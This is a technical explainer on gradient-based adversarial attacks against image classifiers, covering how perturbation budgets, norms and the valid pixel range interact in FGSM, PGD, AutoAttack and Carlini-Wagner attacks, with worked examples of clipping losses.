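# How Limits on Valid Input Values Affect Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks and Their Perturbation Budgets

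## Background: gradient attacks, budgets and valid inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is usually so small that a person would still give the right answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, mentions attacks on spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to find such inputs by following a model's gradients, and the attacks that researchers now use most build on that work.

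An attacker works under two limits. The first is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The second is the valid range of the input values, which optimisation papers call a box constraint. For example, a pixel stored as a number between 0 and 1 cannot be set to 1.08, even if that value would help the attack. Robustness papers report the budget alongside their results, but the valid range often appears only in the code. The two limits interact, which can change what a measured accuracy means.

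### The threat model

A claim of robustness is hard to test unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers do so with a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, whereas a black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Computing a gradient directly requires white-box access.

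The perturbation budget, ε, is part of the attacker's capabilities. In the usual definition, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if its distance from x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. This definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the true class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires x′ to lie in the model's input domain, which for images means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The inputs that are within ε of x and inside the input domain make up the feasible set.

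### Norms and pixel scales

"Distance" needs a definition too, and the literature uses several. Take an image of three pixels and a change of (0.3, −0.4, 0).

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.7.

An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An L2 or L1 budget limits the combined change across all pixel values, so an attack can change a few of them by a large amount. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their numbers alone. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.031 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use on the same dataset.

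Pixel scale also causes confusion. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often divides by 255 to get numbers from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is therefore about a tenth of the MNIST budget, even though it is written as a much larger number.

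Many models also normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which moves the ends of the valid range. The MNIST model in Inkawhich's (2018) PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation*, uses a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so black becomes about −0.42 and white about 2.82. The tutorial's code converts the image back to the 0–1 scale before applying the attack, so ε and the limits 0 and 1 still refer to unnormalised pixel values.

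### What the gradient gives the attacker

A classifier turns an image into a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

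The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel a little raises the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it a little does. The size of the entry is the rate at which the loss changes. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives all the entries.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to argue that many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 0.031, the sum shifts by about 0.95, although each value contributes only about 0.0003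 on average. They hypothesized that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

### The fast gradient sign method

The attack that follows from this argument is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step:

```
FGSM(x, y, ε)
1   g  ← gradient of the loss at (x, y) with respect to x
2   x′ ← x + ε · sign(g)       BUDGET: no pixel moves more than ε
3   x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)        VALID RANGE
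```

Only the sign of the gradient matters, because an L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately and, if the loss is roughly linear, the attacker does best by changing each pixel as much as the budget allows. Line 3 clips the result, replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The formula in the 2014 paper stops at line 2. Later accounts, including the PyTorch tutorial and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), add the clipping.

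Suppose an image has the pixels 0.50, 0.98 and 0.00, the gradient signs are +, + and −, and ε is 0.1.

| Pixel | Gradient sign | After line 2 | After line 3 | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | + | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | + | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.00 | − | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |

The mid-grey pixel changes by the full 0.10 and the nearly white one by only 0.02. The black pixel doesn't change, because the attack needs to darken it and its value is already at the minimum. The L∞ norm of the change is still 0.10, so an evaluator who checks the result in that norm will find that the attack used its full budget, even though the L1 norm has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12.

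### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the full step of size ε, even though the gradient in a deep network changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took repeated small steps and recomputed the gradient each time. They worked on the 0–255 scale, moved each pixel by 1 per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8. After every step, they used a single clipping formula to keep each pixel within both the ε budget and the valid range. With ε = 8, a pixel at 250 can take values from 242 to 255, whereas the budget alone would allow up to 258.

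Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and described the procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from general optimisation. Projection means moving a point to the nearest point of an allowed set, and the "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. For an L∞ budget the attack looks like this:

```
PGD(x, y, ε, step size α, N steps)
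1   z ← x + random values between −ε and ε
2   z ← clip(z, 0, 1)              VALID RANGE
3   repeat N times:
4       g ← gradient of the loss at (z, y) with respect to z
5       z ← z + α · sign(g)
6       z ← clip(z, x − ε, x + ε)  BUDGET
7       z ← clip(z, 0, 1)          VALID RANGE
8   return z
```

Lines 6 and 7 together compute the same result as Kurakin and colleagues' single formula. Clipping is the simplest way to keep an attack inside the valid range, though there are others.

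On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of size 0.01. They also trained networks on the examples that PGD produced, a defence known as adversarial training. For each of five test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

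### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's results count against the conjecture, at least for PGD as people ordinarily run it. They blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with a large step of 2ε and adds momentum from the previous move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Cross-entropy causes numerical trouble when a model gives the true class a probability that rounds to 1, because the gradient then rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), compares the model's raw class scores in a way that does not depend on their overall scale.

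AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a targeted form of DLR, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

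### Why a weak attack flatters the model

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly, both unchanged and after every change the threat model allows. Nobody can check this by brute force. For one CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, so the number of candidate images can have nearly 3,800 digits, and an attack tries perhaps a few hundred of them.

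If an attack finds an error, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, an adversarial example may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, but only if every counted error is on an input that the threat model allows. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe this upper bound in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* and note that a stronger attack gives a tighter one. Much of the literature does not distinguish measured from true robust accuracy and uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack, a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues.

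Their own CIFAR-10 results show how much the bound can depend on the attack. One network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors, was about 36% for FGSM and about 48% for twenty-step PGD. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong test.

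The gap can be much wider. Croce and Hein used APGD to attack a published CIFAR-10 defence, which kept 89.48% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss but 0% when it used the targeted DLR loss. For 48 of 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points.

Even a good attack can be weak in a particular run. Croce and Hein measured 61.74% robust accuracy under APGD for a well-known CIFAR-10 network. Doldo and colleagues later reported 69.35% under APGD, with the same loss and budget, on what appears to be the same network, and 62.02% under plain PGD. They take results like this as evidence that PGD is often the stronger attack, but something in their 2025 set-up probably weakened APGD. Smaller reductions in computation can also affect the results. *Sensitivity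 as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the attack from 100 steps to 40, tested on a quarter of the images, and reports accuracies about 0.5% above the RobustBench scores.

Occasionally a proof supplies the missing lower bound. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's survey was proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack lowered the upper bound to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Most networks have no such guarantee. For them, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) observes, a high score under AutoAttack may result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and AutoAttack has no built-in check to distinguish the two.

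## The inputs an attack can reach

True robust accuracy depends on every input in the feasible set, so it matters exactly which inputs those are. For an original x and a budget ε, the set is:

```
S(x, ε) = { z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε  and  0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }
```

The first condition describes a ball around x, whose shape depends on the norm. The second describes a box, which is the same for every image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, write the box as a limit on the change, so that pixel i can go down by at most xᵢ and up by at most 1 − xᵢ. (A "pixel" here is one stored value, so a colour image has three at each point.) For example, the box lets a pixel at 0.9 go up by at most 0.1 and down by at most 0.9. Because these limits depend on the image, two images attacked with the same ε can have quite different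 feasible sets.

### The interval open to each pixel

Because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, we can look at one pixel at a time. The budget requires x − ε ≤ z ≤ x + ε and the valid range requires 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. Both hold when z is above the higher of the two lower limits and below the lower of the two upper limits:

```
max(0, x − ε)  ≤  z  ≤  min(1, x + ε)
```

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, combine the two limits in this way. Some examples:

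| Original pixel | ε = 8/255 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 to 0.031 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.069 to 0.131 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.949 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 |

At each of these budgets, the black pixel's interval is half as wide as the mid-grey pixel's. The mid-grey pixel's interval covers the whole valid range at ε = 0.5, so a larger budget doesn't widen it, while the black pixel's interval keeps widening until ε = 1.

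L1 and L2 budgets don't give each pixel an interval of its own, because all the pixels share them.

### Stated budget and spent budget

The ε that a paper reports is the stated budget. The spent budget is the size of the change that remains once the input is back inside the valid range, and clipping can make it smaller than the stated one. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, work out by how much. If an attack pushes pixel i by sᵢ, and the pixel has room rᵢ in that direction, then the pixel moves by whichever is smaller:

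```
spent budget = ( Σ min(|sᵢ|, rᵢ)^p )^(1/p)
```

Here p is 1 for the L1 norm and 2 for the L2 norm. In the FGSM example, the attack added 0.1 to the pixels at 0.50 and 0.98 and subtracted 0.1 from the pixel at 0.00. Clipping reduced the L2 norm of this perturbation from 0.173 to 0.102.

An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.173 could make up for clipping by scaling up the perturbation. Scaling up also causes more clipping, so people used to find the right factor by binary search. Rauber and Bethge showed how to calculate it directly, by sorting the pixels according to how soon each one reaches the limit of its valid range. In the example, the factor is about 1.72. The mid-grey pixel then moves by 0.172, the other two stay where clipping had already left them, and the L2 change is back at 0.173. This restores the size of the change but not its direction, since nearly all of it now falls on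 one pixel. With these signs, the three pixels can never produce an L2 change of more than about 0.50, however large the factor.

An attack may use less than its full budget for reasons other than clipping. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) compared ordinary L1 attacks with versions that also capped the change to any single pixel. They noticed that a cap can alter how much of the L1 budget an attack uses, which would make a comparison at equal stated budgets misleading. So they measured how much each successful capped attack had used on an image, and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that amount as its budget. This precaution is sensible whenever two attacks might use different amounts.

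An attack can use its full budget and still be weak, because the budget used measures how far the image moved, not whether it moved in a useful direction. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, compared several attacks under the same L1 budget, per-pixel limits and valid range. Their own attack favoured the parts of the image to which the model was most sensitive. On ten robust models, it succeeded more often than the best of the other matched attacks, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points, without using more of the L1 budget. A specialised L1 attack remained stronger in a separate comparison.

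### How much clipping removes on average

For a one-step L∞ attack such as FGSM, which pushes every pixel by ε, we can estimate the loss without running anything. Suppose that a pixel's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the attack pushes it upwards. Its room is 1 − x, which is then also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − ε the room is at least ε, and the pixel moves by the full ε. With probability ε the room is smaller, and the pixel moves by ε/2 on average. Therefore:

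```
expected move = (1 − ε) · ε  +  ε · (ε/2)
              = ε − ε²/2
```

A downward push gives the same answer, because the room is then x, which is also uniform. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses the same symmetry in one of its proofs. Dividing this answer by ε gives 1 − ε/2, the share of the intended change that remains after clipping.

This share is for the average absolute move, and so for the L1 norm. The L2 norm gives more weight to the pixels that moved the full distance, so the corresponding share for a large image is somewhat higher, at √(1 − 2ε/3).

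| ε | Pixels without room for the full push | Average move | Share spent, L1 norm | Share spent, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 0.031 | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.255 | 85% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 75% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 50% | 58% |

As in the FGSM example, this loss does not change the L∞ norm as long as at least one pixel had room for the full push.

The loss looks negligible at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but it is 15% at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Both estimates rest on assumptions that real images and attacks don't satisfy.

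### Saturated pixels

The formula assumes that all pixel values are equally common. If they were, fewer than 1% of the pixels in an 8-bit image would be exactly black or exactly white. In MNIST, however, most of each image is black background. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes MNIST's pixel values as more binary and CIFAR-10's as more continuous, so the assumption fits CIFAR-10 much better.

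If a pixel is at exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient is as likely to point up as down, the attack moves the pixel inwards by the full ε half of the time and can't move it at all the rest of the time, when the push is outwards. The pixel therefore uses 50% of its budget on average, for any ε up to 1. Reducing ε doesn't raise this share, because a saturated pixel has no room to move outwards by even the smallest step.

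Pixels near the ends of the range therefore matter more than the average loss suggests. The next table combines the two cases, with some pixels at exactly 0 or 1, the rest distributed uniformly, and random gradient signs.

| Pixels at exactly 0 or 1 | Share spent at ε = 8/255 | Share spent at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 88.7% | 78% |
| 80% | 59.7% | 57% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

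With 20% of the pixels saturated and ε = 8/255, the attack loses about 11% of the intended change, and the saturated pixels account for nearly nine tenths of that loss. The uniform formula is thus most misleading at small budgets, where it predicts the least loss.

A pixel less than ε from either end of the valid range can't move by the full ε in both directions, even if it isn't exactly black or white. With a budget of 77 levels on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, any pixel above 178 can't be increased by the full budget.

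The other doubtful assumption is that gradient signs are random. In an image of a handwritten 1, white on black, an attack that tries to erase the stroke will darken white pixels and lighten the black ones around it. These changes move pixel values inward from the limits of the valid range, so clipping removes nothing. If the gradient instead favours making the stroke whiter and the background blacker, clipping removes the whole change to these pixels. The share removed from saturated pixels can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the model and the image. The 50% figure assumes that the signs have no relation to the pixel values.

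Clipping can create a relation between the perturbation and the image where the gradient had none. It removes upward changes at white pixels and downward changes at black ones, so with random signs the average change would be −ε/2 at white pixels and +ε/2 at black ones, which traces the outlines of the picture. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an example in which the averaged perturbations for a photograph of a lemon had brighter colours and followed the lemon's contours more closely with clipping than without it. The study examined whether perturbations contain features that people can recognise, so its experiments omitted clipping to avoid mistaking this effect for a real finding.

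Iterative attacks also depart from the formula. Under PGD, a pixel stuck at 1 can start to move down as soon as its gradient changes sign, and other pixels may drift back towards their original values even though they had room to move further. For PGD, the formula is therefore only a rough guide to how much the valid range reduces the perturbation. The only reliable way to know how much of the budget an attack used is to measure it on the final images.

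### The ceiling budget

Increasing ε can add inputs to the feasible set but never removes any. Once ε is large enough, the set contains every valid image. The smallest ε for which this is true is the ceiling budget.

It is easy to find. The valid image furthest from x is the one that sends each pixel to whichever end of the range is further away. Pixel i then moves by max(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), and so:

```
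ceiling budget = ‖ ( max(x₁, 1 − x₁), …, max(x_d, 1 − x_d) ) ‖
```

Each entry lies between 0.5, for a mid-grey pixel, and 1, for a saturated one. That fixes the lowest and highest ceiling an image can have. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, they are as follows:

| Norm | Ceiling budget | Usual budget | Usual budget as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.5 to 1 | 8/255 | 3.1% to 6.3% |
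| L2 | 27.7 to 55.4 | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| L1 | 1,536 to 3,072 | 12 | 0.4% to 0.8% |

The lower figures are for an image that is mid-grey throughout. The upper figures for L2 and L1 require every pixel to be saturated. An image with uniformly distributed values would have ceilings of about 42 in L2 and 2,304 in L1. In L∞, a single saturated pixel raises the ceiling to 1, so any MNIST digit on a pure black background has a ceiling of exactly 1, and most photographs will come close.

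Accuracy may level off well before ε reaches the L∞ ceiling of 1. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, the feasible set grows only because of pixels whose original values are away from the middle of the valid range. If pixel values are uniformly distributed, half of the pixels can already reach the whole range at ε = 0.75.

An attack that keeps one fixed set of signs reaches its limit before the image's L2 ceiling. The three pixels at 0.50, 0.98 and 0.00 have a ceiling of about 1.49, but the pushes in the earlier example could change them by at most 0.50, because two of them pointed towards the nearer end of the range. For a CIFAR-10 image with uniform values and random signs, the greatest L2 change is about 32, compared with a ceiling of 42. If the L2 change stops growing during an evaluation, it may still be below the image's ceiling because the attack is pushing some pixels towards the nearer end.

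The feasible set should also be kept apart from what an attack finds in it because a real attack can do worse when given a larger set. A perfect attack could not, since the larger set contains every input in the smaller one. Shirian and colleagues ran APGD with an L1 budget on a vision transformer, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of the images when single pixels could change freely, and on 78.75% when no pixel could change by more than 32/255. Every input available in the second run was also available in the first, so the lower figure reflects a poorer search.

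### Why the valid range matters most in L1

The valid range matters most for the usual L1 budget, even though that budget is the smallest of the three as a share of its ceiling. The range's effect depends on how far the budget would let a single pixel move, compared with how far the valid range lets it move.

Under an L∞ budget of 8/255 no pixel can move by more than 0.031, and only pixels within that distance of an end lose anything. An L2 budget of 0.5 comes to about 0.009 per pixel when the attack spreads it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Even an attacker who put all of it on one pixel would move that pixel by 0.5, and every pixel has room for a move of 0.5 in at least one direction. For most pixels, then, the valid range barely changes what these two budgets allow. (By volume the story is different, because small losses multiply over thousands of pixels. That becomes important for high-contrast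 images.)

An L1 budget of 12 would let a single pixel value change by 12, in a range that is only 1 wide. The L1 ball around an image has corners where the entire budget falls on one value. For a CIFAR-10 image there are 6,144 corners, two for each value, and none of them is a valid image. A simple attack would move toward these corners, because if the loss is roughly linear, the best use of an L1 budget is to put all of it on the value with the largest gradient.

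Without the valid range, the best step changes only one pixel. Croce and Hein proved in *Mind the Box* that under the valid range, the best step is to move the pixel with the largest gradient all the way to the end of the range, then do the same with the next largest, and continue until the budget runs out. No pixel can change by more than 1, so using a budget of 12 requires changing at least 12 pixels. If pixel values are uniformly distributed, each can move by 0.5 on average, which suggests about 24 pixels. Croce and Hein calculated an average of 24.7.

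They attribute the strong effect in L1 to the size of the usual budget, which is 12, compared with 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the budget matters relative to the width of the valid range.

Real L1 attacks make large changes to individual pixels, even though they don't go straight to that best step. When Shirian and colleagues ran APGD on CIFAR-10 with L1 budgets of at most 4, the largest change to any pixel was typically about 0.31, ten times what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Many more pixels lack room within the valid range for a change of 0.31 than for one of 8/255.

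Saturated pixels make the choice of pixels especially important here. A saturated pixel can change by a full 1 if its gradient points inwards, but it can't move at all if the gradient points outwards. In an image made up only of black and white pixels, the best step with a budget of 12 would skip all the pixels that can't move and switch exactly 12 others from one end of the range to the other, which uses the whole budget. An attack that chooses pixels by gradient alone and clips afterwards wastes whatever budget it put on pixels that can't move.

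Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) observed in *SparseFool* that common L2 and L∞ attacks mostly ignored the valid range, and that clipping the finished image made little difference to those attacks. Clipping mattered much more for an L1 version of DeepFool, an attack that approximates the classifier as linear and looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. Without clipping, it fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost 100% of the images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Clipping the results to valid values reduced the rate to 13%, and clipping at every iteration instead of at the end did not improve it.

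## How attacks are kept inside the valid range

The way an attack stays within the valid range can determine whether it works, as the L1 version of DeepFool shows. Besides clipping, some attacks use an optimiser that accepts bounds, some express pixel values in a form that can't leave the range, and others take the range into account when choosing each step.

Many of these methods come from attacks without a fixed budget, which search for the smallest change that causes the model to make an error. The valid range is the only hard limit in these attacks, so its effects are easier to see than in PGD, where the budget and the range both limit the change.

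### An optimiser with built-in bounds

Szegedy and colleagues, one of the groups that developed gradient-based attacks in 2013, used the optimiser L-BFGS-B. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the problem it solved like this:

```
minimise    c · ‖x − x′‖²  +  loss(x′, t)
subject to  0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i
```

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the loss is low when the model predicts t. The constant c sets the weight on the distance. If c is too large, the image stays so close to the original that it keeps its label. The attack therefore solves the problem with different values of c to find the one that gives the closest adversarial example.

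L-BFGS-B estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent gradients. The final B stands for the bounds on the variables. At each step, the algorithm identifies which pixels would reach 0 or 1, holds them there and optimises over the rest. A pixel held at a limit can move away from it later if its gradient changes sign.

The drawback is that the bounds are built into this one optimiser. Carlini and Wagner preferred Adam, which combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable, because they found it the fastest at producing adversarial examples. Adam does not enforce bounds, so they compared three ways of adding them.

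### Clipping after each step

The simplest is the one that PGD uses:

```
x′ ← clip(x′ − step, 0, 1)
```

Clipping can work poorly with an optimiser that stores information about earlier steps, because it changes the image but not the stored information. Suppose a pixel has a velocity v, which the optimiser updates as v ← 0.9v + g, where g is +1 if the attack should brighten the pixel and −1 if it should darken it. If the pixel is already white and g is +1 for ten steps, the pixel stays white, but v grows from 0 to about 6.5. If g then changes to −1, v takes five steps to become negative, and the pixel stays white for the first four. Without momentum, it would start to darken immediately.

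APGD largely avoids this problem because it computes momentum from the image's actual change in the previous step, which is zero for a pixel stuck at 1.

*TACO* (2024), which optimises a camouflage texture for trucks to fool object detectors, also criticises clipping. It argues that if the updates push many pixels outside the range, clipping can "zero out" important gradient information, which slows the attack and leads to worse solutions. However, clipping after a step leaves the gradient intact and removes only the part of the step that goes outside the range. The gradient does become zero when the clip is inside the objective.

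### Clipping inside the objective

In this version, the optimiser can give a pixel any value, and the attack clips only the copy that goes into the model. If f is the part of the objective that measures how far the model is from predicting t, the attack replaces f(x′) with:

```
f( clip(x′, 0, 1) )
```

The optimiser's stored information now always matches its variables, but a pixel can get stuck outside the valid range. Suppose an early step takes a pixel from 0.98 to 1.08. The model receives 1.00, as it would if the pixel were at 1.07 or 1.09, so the derivative of f with respect to this pixel is zero. Gradient descent therefore can't move the pixel back, even if darkening it to 0.7 would help later on.

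The distance term in the objective can still move the pixel back towards its original value if the attack measures distance before clipping. An attack with a fixed budget usually has no such term, so the pixel would stay stuck.

### Changing the variable

Carlini and Wagner's third method introduces a new variable w for each pixel and lets the optimiser change w instead of the pixel value:

```
x′ = ½ (tanh w + 1)
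```

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever w is. The optimiser needs no bounds and the attack needs no clip. The price is that pixels near the ends of the range respond weakly to changes in w:

```
dx′/dw = ½ (1 − tanh² w) = 2x′(1 − x′)
```

| Pixel value x′ | w | dx′/dw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.020 |
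| 0.999 | 3.45 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

In plain gradient descent, this derivative reduces a pixel's movement twice, first by shrinking the gradient with respect to w and then by shrinking the pixel change that results from a given change in w. A pixel at 0.99 therefore moves about 640 times less than a mid-grey pixel whose brightness has the same effect on the objective. Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, which roughly cancels one of the two reductions, so the pixel at 0.99 moves about 25 times less. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all reached equally good solutions, but Adam got there much faster.

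Exactly black or white pixels are a problem because their w is infinite. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by using a factor slightly larger than ½ in the formula. Another way is to start a black pixel at, say, 0.000001. Its w is then about −6.9 and its derivative with respect to w is about 0.000002, so the pixel hardly moves at first. If Adam changes w by 0.01 per step, the pixel needs about 460 steps to reach 0.01. That is a small part of the 10,000 iterations that Carlini and Wagner ran, but a typical PGD attack on MNIST, where most pixels are black, takes only 40 steps.

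The same idea can handle an L∞ budget and the valid range together. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) first works out how far each pixel may move down and up, and then maps w onto that interval:

```
lower = −min(x, ε)
upper =  min(1 − x, ε)
change = lower + (upper − lower) · ½ (tanh w + 1)
```

This formula removes both clips, but w is still infinite for an unchanged saturated pixel. A black pixel, for example, can only move up, so its original value is the lower end of its interval. The strongest L∞ attacks also tend to move most pixels by the full ε, which the formula approaches but never reaches. For a mid-grey pixel, w = 2.3 gives 98% of ε.

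### How the three methods compared

Carlini and Wagner tested the three methods on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For each case, they tried 20 values of the constant that balances distance against misclassification, and ran 10,000 iterations of Adam for each value. They also tried seven versions of f. The best version compared the model's raw class scores, or logits, and every attack using it succeeded. The table gives the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial examples for this version, where lower is better.

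| Target label | Tanh variable | Clip inside the objective | Clip after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the objective required changes 12% to 24% larger than the tanh variable did, as expected if some pixels got stuck. Clipping after each step did as well as the tanh variable, even though Carlini and Wagner ran it with Adam. Their 10,000 iterations were enough to make up for any harm from the mismatch with Adam's stored information.

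With weaker versions of f, the tanh variable was the least reliable of the three methods. When f compared probabilities instead of logits, attacks using the tanh variable found an adversarial example for a random target in 44% of cases, against 74% for clipping after each step. For the hardest target, the rates were 18% and 53%. Carlini and Wagner still chose the tanh variable for their L2 attack, which became one of the field's standard attacks. Their results support avoiding a clip inside the objective, but give little reason to prefer tanh to clipping after each step. Since these attacks have no fixed budget, the comparison concerns only the valid range.

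### Solving each step with the range included

All the methods so far choose a direction without considering the range and deal with the range separately. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, made it part of the choice. Like DeepFool, they approximate the classifier as linear near the current image. Let m be the margin by which the true class leads a rival class, and let g be the gradient of the rival's score minus the true class's score. The smallest valid change that closes the margin solves this problem:

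```
minimise    ‖δ‖
subject to  g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d ≥ m
            −xᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ for every i
```

The solution depends on the norm:

- In L2, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient until it reaches the end of the range. The attack increases the common factor until the margin closes.
- In L1, pixels move to the end of the range one by one, largest gradient first, as in Croce and Hein's best L1 step. The last pixel moves only as far as necessary.
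- In L∞, every pixel moves by the same distance in the direction of its gradient's sign, or to the end of the range if that is nearer.

In each case, the algorithm sorts the pixels and then scans the sorted list for the point where the margin reaches zero. Sorting d values takes time proportional to d log d. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 36,000 comparisons, which is negligible compared with running the network.

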